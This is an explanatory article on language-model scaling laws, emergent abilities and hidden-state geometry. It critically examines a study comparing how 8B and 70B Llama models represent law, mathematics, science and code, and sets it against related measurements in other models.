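# Forecasting emergent abilities and planning training compute when scale reorganises some domains and not others

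## Background: scaling laws, sudden abilities and internal representations

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word, in a text. Its predictions improve as developers give it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and more text. The improvement is so regular that developers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of small training runs and use it to estimate how well a much larger run will perform. Developers rely on scaling laws because they can usually afford only one run of the largest size, and they must choose the model's size and the amount of text before it starts.

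A scaling law normally describes an average over all the training text. Particular abilities can improve much less regularly, staying at chance level across a long series of models and then rising sharply. Domains, meaning kinds of material or task such as law, code, mathematics or factual recall, may also respond differently to scale. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one and reported that the two encode legal reasoning very differently but mathematical reasoning in much the same way. If that pattern is general and is related to what the models can do, a developer who plans from the average could choose a scale that is larger than one domain needs and too small for another.

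### Training compute and how to split it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that a developer spends on training. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six by counting operations per token. To process a token, a model with N parameters uses each one in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4N, for a total of 6N. The estimate leaves out some operations that increase with the length of text the model reads at once. It also assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so researchers count only these active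 parameters, as *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) does.

Scaling laws usually predict a model's loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. The loss at a single position is 0.69 nats if the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, and 2.3 nats if it gives it one tenth.

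Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows a power law. When only model size limits performance, the loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. When a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the exponent for compute is about −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The gains are slow, but the trends held over more than six orders of magnitude.

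They estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) replaced this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. One of their three methods fixed the compute at nine levels, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and at each level trained models of many sizes, giving the small ones more tokens and the large ones fewer. Plotting final loss against model size at each level gives a valley-shaped IsoFLOP curve. Models on the left are too small to make use of all their data, models on the right have seen too little data for their size, and the bottom marks the compute-optimal split.

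Another of their methods fitted one formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. Setting D = C/(6N) and minimising over N gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so at the optimum a one per cent increase in parameters reduces the loss as much as a one per cent increase in tokens. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted exponents were 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D, and the other two methods gave values within 0.01 of one half.

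Part of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from how parameters were counted. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point out that Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters, while Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which store the vocabulary and make up a large share of the total in small models. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all runs, which made short training look worse than it was.

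Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic), though with only one model of each kind, those four results could be due to chance. They also repeated the IsoFLOP experiment on code from GitHub and again found that parameters and tokens should grow together. But two domains can share a growth rate and still have different best model sizes at any given budget, so this result doesn't show whether one split between parameters and tokens suits both.

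Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the optimal number of training tokens is 20.2 billion for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205.1 billion for one with 10 billion, hence the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. For N parameters and D tokens, training compute is C ≈ 6ND, which becomes 120N² when D = 20N. With 6 × 10²¹ FLOP of compute, N² is therefore 5 × 10¹⁹, which gives about 7.1 billion parameters and 141 billion tokens. The same compute could also train a model with 14.1 billion parameters on 71 billion tokens, or one with 3.5 billion parameters on 283 billion tokens, so all three lie on one IsoFLOP curve.

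Developers now train far past this ratio. The median dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) with 1 to 10 billion parameters is trained on about 1,040 tokens per parameter, according to a survey of 257 models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026). At that ratio, the 7.1-billion-parameter model above would need about 7.4 trillion tokens and 52 times the training compute. Developers do this because a smaller model uses less compute for every query it answers, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) explains. "Compute-optimal" therefore means only the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute.

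### Three ways for an ability to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. As scale increases, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

Wei and colleagues' clearest example of a sudden ability is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). LaMDA models improved sharply at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters). The threshold therefore depends on the model family and its training data as much as on the task. Wei and colleagues make this point too, and add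 that better data may produce an ability with less compute or fewer parameters.

Failure below a threshold is also hard to interpret. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance when given one example of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, scored above chance without the redesign they had proposed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the dispute over how many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring.

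Wei and colleagues' definition covers only abilities that appear suddenly as model size increases. People also call an ability "emergent" when it is absent early in a single training run and present later. In a third case, model size and compute stay fixed and the ability appears when the developer changes the data. Applying evidence about one case to another requires an argument.

When researchers compare models of different sizes, each data point is a separate, finished model. Bigger models usually get more compute too, and sometimes different data, so a jump between two of them can have several causes. Researchers can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training. The model's size stays constant, so a jump between checkpoints has fewer possible causes. But a checkpoint is a poor substitute for a shorter finished run. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a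 model stopped partway through a long learning-rate schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ended at that point.

The mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that comes from one dataset or domain. In the example above, raising legal text from 1% to 5% of 141 billion tokens would increase it from 1.4 billion to 7.1 billion tokens without changing the model size or total compute. If the model learned almost no law at 1% but a good deal at 5%, someone who looked only at a series of models trained at 1% might conclude that learning law requires greater scale, when more legal text would have been enough.

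### Hidden states and their geometry

As a model processes a text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The list has 4,096 numbers in the smaller of the two models that Anderson compared and 8,192 in the larger. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Recording the hidden state at the last token of each of a few thousand legal questions gives a cloud of points, which are the model's representations of the legal domain. Researchers call the shape of this cloud the geometry of the representations, and reorganisation means a marked change in that shape as scale or training increases.

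A point on a flat, square sheet of paper hanging at an angle in a room has three coordinates, but the sheet extends in only two directions. Principal component analysis finds those directions. It picks the direction in which the points spread most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on, and records the share of the total variance each covers. For the sheet, the first two components cover all the variance.

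Rolling the sheet into a tube spreads the points in all three directions, so two components are no longer enough. An ant on the sheet could still move only along the tube or around it, so the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways to move, is still two.

Effective dimension, or d95, is the number of principal components needed to cover 95% of the variance. It is two for the flat sheet and three for the tube. Intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a point can move along the surface, is two for both. The two measures can differ greatly in language models. Anderson found d95 values of up to 501 in clouds whose estimated intrinsic dimension was between 15 and 25. A falling d95 may therefore mean that a rolled-up surface has flattened while its intrinsic dimension stayed the same.

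Effective rank, or RankMe, avoids the arbitrary cut-off at 95%. As defined in *RankMe* (2022), it starts from the singular values of the set of vectors, which for a centred cloud are proportional to its spread (its standard deviation) along each principal direction. Divide each by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum is the entropy of the shares. The effective rank is ten if ten directions have equal spread, and close to one if a single direction has nearly all of it.

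Both d95 and effective rank can fall even when no direction shrinks. If the cloud with ten equal directions is stretched tenfold along one of them, that direction has 100 of the 109 units of variance, d95 drops from 10 to 5, and effective rank drops from 10 to 5.7. Someone who saw only these two summaries might report that the representations had collapsed into half as many dimensions, although the other nine directions have the same spread as before.

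Effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) calculates effective rank from shares of variance, that is, from squared singular values. For the stretched cloud, this version gives 1.6, while the original gives 5.7. Effective rank also cannot exceed the number of texts in the sample or the length of the vectors, whichever is smaller, so a sample of 300 questions gives a rank of at most 300 in any model.

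Intrinsic dimension is the hardest of the three to measure because researchers have to estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) tested the two most common estimators on up to 200 points spaced evenly along a helix, a curve with an intrinsic dimension of one. Both gave the wrong dimension, and one estimate grew without limit as the number of points increased. Anderson's range of 15 to 25 comes from one of these two estimators.

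### What disappears in an average

The loss on a mixed text is the average of the losses on its domains, weighted by each domain's share of the tokens. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the validation loss, which is measured on text held back from training, as a weighted combination of everything the model should learn.

Suppose that law makes up 5% of the tokens and that, at some scale, the loss on law suddenly falls by 1 nat while the loss on everything else stays the same. This is a very large improvement on law, because the probability the model gives to the correct next token rises by a typical factor of 2.7. But the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 nat. If the average was 2.2 nats, it falls by 2.3%, less than half the reduction that the formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives for doubling the parameters.

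A careful experimenter could still notice a drop of 0.05 nat in the average loss. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* reports that a scaling law fitted to models of 60 to 271 million parameters predicted the loss at 778 million to within 0.3%. Repeating a run with a different seed, the random number that fixes its starting weights and data order, changed the loss by about 0.001. A sudden drop of 0.05 nat, or 2.3%, would be much larger than either error. But the experimenter could not tell from the average which domain had improved, and the same improvement in a domain with 0.5% of the tokens would lower the average by only 0.005 nat, which is within the error of the fit. If the drop happens at a scale beyond the largest of the small runs, their average loss may not show it.

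Many small jumps can also add up to a smooth curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a model acquires separate skills one at a time, starting with the most often used, and frequency of use falls off as a power law, then total loss also follows a power law. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps within single training runs. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by how their individual losses fell over time. The groups matched the positions of the digits. When they also divided each example's loss among different directions of movement in the model's parameters, they found another group, for carrying a digit. A smooth average loss curve is therefore equally weak evidence for hidden jumps and for gradual learning in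 every domain, since either could produce it.

### Geometry, ability and prediction

The idea that scale reorganises some domains and not others combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the geometry of a domain's representations changes, which researchers can check by measuring hidden states for the same texts in two models or two checkpoints. The second is that ability in the domain changes, which requires test results. The third is that researchers could have predicted either change from smaller models or earlier checkpoints, which requires a forecast and then a larger run to compare it with.

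The first claim can hold without the second. Li and colleagues found that effective rank fell, rose and fell again during training while the loss went down almost steadily. They also tested OLMo-2 7B, an open model that answered 97.0% of a set of science questions correctly. When they removed the ten directions with the most variance from its hidden states, accuracy was still 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 15.5%. Much of what the model needed for the task lay in directions with little variance, which hardly affect d95. d95 could therefore change a lot while an ability stays the same, or hardly change when an ability does.

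Predicting an ability takes more than matching it to geometry, because even a perfect match might come too late to use. A developer who wants to change a plan needs a precursor, which is an internal signal that changes before the ability appears. The developer needs to find it in a pilot run, a small training run made to predict the result of a larger one. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 77 times the compute of training an 8-billion-parameter one. If a difference in geometry shows up only once both models are trained, the developer finds it after using that compute.

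## Comparing released models: what changes between 8 and 70 billion parameters

The least compute-intensive way to look for reorganisation is to compare the hidden states of two finished models of different sizes on the same questions. Anderson did this in January 2026 with two models from Meta's Llama family and questions from four domains. The hidden states for the legal questions differed between the two models, but this doesn't establish Anderson's claim that scale restructures law and leaves mathematics alone. The study's figures don't show that mathematics stayed the same, and they can't show that size caused the difference in law.

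### Two models and four sets of questions

The smaller model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The larger is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. "Instruct" means that Meta trained the models further, after they had learned to predict text, to follow instructions. Anderson took the questions from public datasets:

- Law: 5,000 opinions of the US Supreme Court, which the model has to sort into 14 issue areas such as criminal procedure or civil rights.
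- Mathematics: 7,473 school word problems from GSM8K.
- Science: 500 graduate-level questions from GPQA.
- Code: 164 problems from HumanEval, each asking for a Python function that fits a description.

The legal task is closer to sorting by topic than to arguing a case, although Anderson calls it legal reasoning throughout. An earlier pilot tested only the 8B model and used a different legal dataset, CaseHOLD, in which the model must pick the right citation out of five.

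Each model answered every question step by step, always choosing the most probable next token and stopping after at most 512 tokens. Anderson then ran each question and answer through the model again and saved the last layer's hidden states. The state at the final token of the prompt is h₀, and the states at the T tokens of the answer are h₁ to h_T. Anderson calls this sequence a trajectory. The two models together produced about 26,000 trajectories.

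Much of the study depends only on h₀, the model's state after it has read a question but before it has written anything. Each question gives one h₀ state, and a domain's d95 (the number of principal components needed to cover 95% of the variance), intrinsic dimension and clustering are all computed from these states. These measures therefore can't show how the model reaches an answer.

The last prompt token is also the same for every question, because it belongs to the fixed template that marks where the reply begins. The model computes the first word of its reply from the last layer's state at that token. If the 70B model began nearly all its legal answers with the same phrase while the 8B model began its answers in different ways, d95 could fall for that reason alone. Anderson doesn't report how the answers began.

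### Crystalline, liquid and lattice

The table gives the main results for each domain. Alignment measures how similarly the hidden states move from the start of an answer to its end. The ratio compares d95 across questions with d95 within a single answer.

| Domain | d95, 8B → 70B | Alignment, 8B → 70B | Ratio, 8B → 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 → 274 | 0.72 → 0.94 | 9.82 → 0.98 |
| Science | 237 → 235 | up by 0.15 | 4.65 → 1.03 |
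| Mathematics | 501 → 501 | 0.95–0.96 at both sizes | 9.82 → 9.82 |
| Code | 115 → 92 | 0.46 → 0.63 | 1.12 → 1.10 |

Anderson sorts these results into three "phases", by analogy with physics. Law at 70B is "crystalline" because its states need far fewer dimensions and its answers all move in nearly the same direction. Science and mathematics are "liquid", meaning diffuse and unaffected by scale. Code is a "lattice" because its states fall into separate clusters.

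The proposed explanation is that law is a closed system in which precedent limits the acceptable arguments, so a large enough model can learn a standard method for legal questions. On this account, science has no such fixed structure, and a new physics problem needs a new approach. This may be reasonable for science, but it fits the mathematics questions in GSM8K badly. School arithmetic has stricter rules and more standard methods than constitutional law, so if closed rules make a domain crystallise, GSM8K should have crystallised first.

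### Why 501 appears three times

The d95 value is 501 in three of the eight conditions: law at 8B, mathematics at 8B and mathematics at 70B. That would be a strange coincidence, since the datasets are different and the larger model's hidden states are twice as long.

The ratios offer a clue. Besides the global d95, calculated across questions, Anderson calculated a local d95 for each answer, using the states h₀ to h_T, and took the median over all answers. The published ratio is global d95 divided by local d95, so anyone can recover the local value:

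- Law at 8B, and mathematics at both sizes: 501 / 9.82 ≈ 51
- Science at 8B: 237 / 4.65 ≈ 51

Three conditions share a global value of 501, and four share a local value of 51. A ceiling in the calculation would explain both. Software for principal component analysis usually lets the user limit the number of components to save time. Suppose the limit was 500 for the global calculation and 50 for the local one, and the program returned the limit plus one whenever those components explained less than 95% of the variance. Every condition that needed more components would then have a value of exactly 501 or 51.

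This is an inference from the published numbers. Anderson mentions no such limit, and the code that would show whether it exists doesn't seem to be public. The paper, posted in January 2026, has no link to code. In it, Anderson promises to release the code once the paper is accepted and to share it with qualified researchers on request until then.

If the component count had a ceiling of 500, a reported value of 501 means only "more than 500". The fall in law from 501 to 274 would then be larger than the reported 45%. In mathematics, both models needed more than 500 components, so the true number could have doubled or halved between 8B and 70B without changing the table. The claim that scale leaves the dimension of mathematics untouched would then have no support.

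Science is the one domain where a stable d95 seems to be a real measurement, since 237 and 235 are both well below 500. But two clouds can need the same number of components and still arrange the questions differently. How much models agree also depends a lot on which distances researchers compare. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared how 16 models arrange the same sentences. The correlation between two models' distances averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Matching dimension counts are much weaker evidence that two models are alike than either of those comparisons.

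The fall in law is also hard to interpret, because d95 can drop when a few directions gain variance, even if none disappear. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, found an extreme case in an early layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. One direction had so much of the variance that a rule like d95, even with a stricter cut-off, needed only that one. Yet keeping a tenth of all the directions reproduced the original vectors poorly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 would be perfect). Anderson doesn't publish the variance of each component, so readers can't tell whether the legal states lost directions or a few directions became dominant.

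### The ratio behind "untangling"

Anderson reads the ratio of global to local d95 as a measure of tangling. A high ratio is supposed to mean that the states lie on a folded surface, and a ratio of one that the surface is flat. Anderson therefore interprets the drop in law from 9.82 to 0.98 as a tenfold untangling, and presents this as the mechanism of crystallisation.

Working backwards shows that most of the tenfold drop in law's ratio of global to local d95 comes from the local value, which rose from 51 at 8B to about 280 at 70B, a factor of 5.5. The global value fell from 501 to 274, a factor of 1.8. If 51 was a ceiling, the true size of the local rise is unknown. The ceiling can't have applied everywhere, since the local values for both law at 70B and code at 8B (about 103) exceeded it. Anderson appears to have run some conditions with the limit and others without it, with law limited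 at 8B but not at 70B.

The study also contradicts itself on the ratio for law at 8B, which is 9.82 in its results section but about 1.1 in its discussion section. If 1.1 is correct, the ratio barely changed between 8B and 70B. The lower figure may come from the CaseHOLD pilot or from a run without the ceiling, but Anderson doesn't explain it.

Science changes almost exactly as law does, falling from 4.65 to 1.03, although Anderson classes it as unaffected by scale and calls its untangling partial. The global d95 for science hardly changed, so nearly all of the fall comes from the local value, which rose from 51 to about 228.

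Even a correct calculation wouldn't measure folding, because the local cloud is not a small patch of the global one. The global cloud has one point for each question, all at the same position in the text, while the local cloud has one point for each token of a single answer. Two clouds can both need 280 components without sharing any directions. Comparing d95 with intrinsic dimension would be a better way to assess folding. Anderson's estimates of intrinsic dimension are between 15 and 25 in all eight conditions, so for law at 70B d95 is still more than ten times as large, which is hard to reconcile with a surface that has become completely flat.

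### Alignment, clusters and oscillation

Anderson calculated alignment by taking the displacement of each answer, Δ = h_T − h₀, averaging the displacements over all questions in the domain, and measuring the cosine between each displacement and that average. If the mean cosine were 1, all answers would move in the same direction. Mean alignment in law rose by 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.30), which Anderson interprets as convergence on a standard path of legal reasoning.

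Mathematics scores 0.95 to 0.96 at both sizes, higher than law, which is classed as crystalline. Mathematics is classed as liquid, but Anderson defines that phase by moderate alignment and low clustering. By this measure, mathematics was already crystalline in the 8B model.

High alignment may also result from trajectories sharing start and end points. All trajectories start at the same template token, and answers that finish within 512 tokens end with the same end-of-text marker. Answers that hit the limit stop mid-sentence at an arbitrary word. Where nearly all answers finish, the displacements run between two almost fixed points, so they will be similar whatever the subject. School word problems have short solutions, so most of them probably finish. Long legal analyses may not, and law's rise in alignment could mean only that the 70B model finished more often. Counting the answers that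 reached 512 tokens would test this, but Anderson doesn't give the count.

The confidence intervals are also oddly wide. A cosine can't exceed 1, so scores that average 0.95 can't vary much. With 7,473 problems, the interval for the difference between the two models should be no wider than about ±0.01. Anderson reports about ±0.06 for mathematics, which one could expect from roughly 200 problems or fewer, so the alignment results may rest on a far smaller sample than the full datasets. Whatever the sample size, resampling questions measures only how much the result depends on the choice of questions, not how much two separately trained 70B models would differ.

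Anderson reduced the h₀ states to 50 principal components, grouped them into different numbers of clusters and kept the grouping with the best silhouette score. A point's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Scores near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, and scores near 0 mean overlapping ones. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the score for code rose from 0.13 to 0.42 and the best number of clusters rose from two to five. Anderson suggests that these clusters are programming strategies, such as recursion or dynamic programming.

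That is possible, but h₀ comes before the model has written any code, and Anderson doesn't report what the problems in each cluster have in common. The clusters could equally be groups of problems with similarly worded descriptions. With 164 problems, the five clusters average about 33 problems each, so someone could read them to check.

Anderson's last measure, coherence, is the average cosine between consecutive steps through the answer, such as h₁ − h₀ and h₂ − h₁. It is close to −0.4 for every domain and both model sizes. Anderson interprets this as a universal zigzag that may come from the interplay between the transformer's attention and feed-forward layers.

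A cosine of −0.4 between neighbouring steps is not far from what unconnected points would give. Suppose that the hidden states follow no path and scatter independently around a common centre with total variance s². Neighbouring steps share one state, which enters one step with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign, so their dot product averages −s². Each step has an average squared length of 2s², so the cosine is about −s²/2s² = −0.5. The observed value suggests that successive words produce fairly different final states, which is true of most text.

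### Unequal samples and different releases

d95 can't be safely compared between domains because their datasets differ so much in size. A cloud of n points spreads in at most n − 1 directions, so d95 can't exceed 163 for code or 499 for science. Anderson calls code the most compact domain, with d95 values of 115 and 92 at the two model sizes. But those values are 71% and 56% of the maximum, against 47% for science at both sizes, so by this measure code is less compact than science. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that all existing measures of global dimensionality are sensitive to the number of samples. Anderson could have checked whether code was still the most compact domain by recalculating d95 with 164 questions from each.

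Comparing one domain across the two models avoids this problem but introduces another, because the models differ in release as well as size. The 8B model is from Llama 3, which accepts about 8,000 tokens at a time, and the 70B model is from Llama 3.1, which accepts about 128,000. Supreme Court opinions can be longer than 8,000 tokens, and Anderson gives no rule for shortening them. The 8B model may have received shortened opinions where the 70B model received whole ones, or it may have had to process texts longer than any in its training. The questions in the other three domains are short, so this difference between the releases would affect only law. It could produce the published pattern even if size had no effect. Running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same opinions would be an inexpensive way to test this.

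The models also differ in width, and measures of geometry can respond to width for purely statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined reports that models become more alike as they grow. It found that similarity scores rose with model width and depth even without real similarity. After a correction, the trend in global geometry largely vanished, and only the similarity of local neighbourhoods remained. Anderson's comparison lacks a correction of this kind, such as a baseline from random states of the same width.

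### What two sizes can tell a planner

Anderson concludes from these results that researchers should look for the critical sizes at which a domain crystallises, because an average scaling curve mixes domains that respond differently. Developers might then aim for those sizes rather than scale up smoothly. For science, Anderson expects more from retrieving documents or combining several models than from adding parameters.

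This advice depends on a jump, because a steady decline would give a developer no boundary to aim for. Two model sizes can't show which of these occurred. Taken at face value, the d95 values for law fall from 501 at 8 billion parameters to 274 at 70 billion. A steady decline of about 18% for each doubling of size fits both values, but so does a curve that stays at 501 up to 40 billion and then drops all at once. At 30 billion parameters, the steady decline predicts a d95 of about 350 and the jump predicts 501, and only a model of roughly that size could tell them apart.

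Anderson concedes this point and proposes measurements at 14, 33 and 405 billion parameters. Anderson also acknowledges that the study covers one model family and only English text, that the datasets differ in size, difficulty and answer format, and that an association between scale and geometry doesn't establish a cause.

A more serious gap is that Anderson gives no accuracy for either model in any of the four domains. The study therefore doesn't show whether the 70B model sorted the legal opinions better than the 8B model, or whether it improved more in law than in science. No test score supports the statement that the larger model reasons better and differently about law.

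The only accuracy the study reports, 63.6%, is for a pair of small networks, not for the language models themselves. Anderson trained one network to predict the final state h_T from h₀ and the first step, h₁ − h₀, and the other to read the answer from the predicted state. On legal classification, this method beat the baselines by ten percentage points. Anderson presents this as evidence that crystalline geometry makes an endpoint predictable. But the states came from the 8B model, in which law isn't crystalline, and Anderson leaves the test on the 70B model to future work. The study also gives no comparable figure for science or mathematics. It therefore leaves open whether geometry predicts what a model can do.

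### The hyperbolicity atlas

In September 2026, Yang, Hu and colleagues published a broader comparison, *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*. They took more than 800,000 measurements across four domains and every layer of ten open models to test whether the distances between a prompt's hidden states resemble distances in a tree, as one might expect if a model arranges words in a hierarchy.

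The test uses four points at a time. Four points can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of the distances within the two pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. The score is half the gap between them, divided by the largest distance between any two points in the prompt. It is zero for a perfect tree and rises as the distances become less tree-like.

The medians Yang and colleagues published run from 0.31 to 0.996, which is too high for the formula they printed. The triangle inequality keeps this score at or below 0.5 for any set of points, and the maximum is about 0.29 for the ordinary straight-line distances they used. The program must have calculated something other than the printed formula, or scaled it differently, so it is unclear what the scores indicate about trees. They still come from one procedure applied to all ten models, so they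 can show whether some property of the hidden states varies more with size, with training or with domain.

To study the effect of size, Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, in both general and mathematics versions. Their results can also be used to compare an instruction-tuned 7B model with its counterpart of the same size trained on code. The table gives the change in the median score at the last layer.

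| Domain | General model, 1.5B → 7B | Maths model, 1.5B → 7B | 7B instruct → 7B code instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | +0.024 | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| Code | +0.021 | +0.093 | −0.101 |
| Resolving pronouns | −0.022 | +0.039 | −0.055 |
| Common misconceptions | −0.051 | +0.031 | +0.001 |

In the general model, the score rises with size in two domains and falls in the other two. The pooled change across all domains is −0.029 for the general model and +0.035 for the mathematics model. An average can hide opposite changes, as Anderson argued. But the changes are small, and a domain's score can rise in one version of the model and fall in the other, so it is hard to say that law, code or mathematics has its own characteristic response to scale.

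In the last column, where model size is constant, training on code shifted the score for code prompts by 0.101 and left the scores for mathematics and misconceptions unchanged. Training data can evidently reorganise one domain and leave another unchanged, which is the pattern that Anderson attributes to scale. Models of similar size differ even more. On code, the 7B mathematics model and the 7B code model are 0.256 apart, several times as much as most of the shifts that came with size.

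Yang and colleagues also included two Llama models of equal size, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no instruction training. Their scores are almost identical for mathematics (0.418 and 0.422) and pronouns (0.445 and 0.444), but differ for code (0.448 and 0.522) and misconceptions (0.405 and 0.468). The models differ in both release and instruction training, so the cause is unclear, but it can't be the number of parameters. Anderson's two models also come from these two releases.

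Layer depth mattered more than any other factor. In the middle layers of the general 7B model, the score was between 0.995 and 0.996 in every domain, and the domains' scores diverged only towards the last layer. Studies of the last layer alone, such as Anderson's, therefore measure models where differences in training show up most. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting several layers and matching models by family, size and domain before comparing them.

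The atlas doesn't test Anderson's result for law directly, because it has no legal texts, compares sizes only up to 7 billion parameters, and measures distances between the tokens of a prompt rather than between questions. It does suggest that measuring before the answer begins, as Anderson did, may lose less than one would fear, at least when comparing the general model with the code model. For 50 code problems, Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement on text that the models had written themselves, and the gap between the two models was 0.254, close to the 0.242 measured on the prompts.

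### Other families and sizes in between

Nobody appears to have repeated Anderson's comparison by domain at sizes between 8 and 70 billion parameters, or in another model family. Several studies of related properties in more models agree best with the part of Anderson's results that involves no reorganisation.

Other studies support Anderson's finding that intrinsic dimension is stable. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) estimated it for 28 open models on multiple-choice questions from several subjects, using the last token of the prompt as Anderson did. Most values lay between 5 and 37 regardless of model size, although larger models tended to end with lower values. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found peaks of 19 to 22 in six models from three families, close to Anderson's range of 15 to 25. The property that other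 researchers have confirmed therefore hardly differs between domains or model sizes.

*When Less is More* (2026) reports the effective rank of the vectors into which Qwen3 models compress a long text. Across five models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the rank rose slowly and without a jump, from 857 to 1,033, 1,067, 1,134 and 1,169. The hidden states became five times as wide over the same range, so the rank fell from about 85% to 23% of the available dimensions. A researcher could therefore describe the same models as expanding or compressing, depending on whether they used the absolute rank or its share of the width. These figures don't separate domains, so they could miss a jump in one domain.

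Kim scanned 58 models from 14 families, between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and counted the components needed to reproduce the activity inside the feed-forward part of each layer. In most models, the middle layers need more components than the first and last ones. Model family accounts for about half of the differences in how uneven this layer-by-layer profile is. The kind of text hardly changed the profile's shape in Qwen3-8B, the one model where Kim checked this. Its profiles on six text collections, including exam questions, encyclopaedia articles and Chinese web pages, correlated at 0.94 or higher. Correlation ignores the overall level of the profiles, so a domain could still need more components in every layer. But the results are some evidence that the layout of a model's dimensions depends more on its family than on the kind of text it processes.

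Other results conflict with Anderson's picture of mathematics as diffuse. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) examined value vectors, which carry the information that attention passes between tokens. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, a single direction accounted for about 81% of the variance when all the prompts were mathematical, compared with 12% to 25% when the prompts were mixed. Two other small models showed the same pattern. Anderson's finding concerns final hidden states, not value vectors, so the two findings can both be true, but in that case mathematics is diffuse only under a particular measurement.

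Instruction tuning can reverse how a model's hidden states differ between reasoning and factual recall. *The Spectral Geometry of Thought* (Liu, 2026) summarises the spectrum of the hidden states in one number, α, for 11 models. During reasoning, α was lower than during factual recall in base models but higher in instruction-tuned models. Liu also reports a scaling law for α during reasoning, but it is fitted to four Qwen models and explains 46% of the variation. Four points with no underlying trend would produce a fit at least that good about one time in three.

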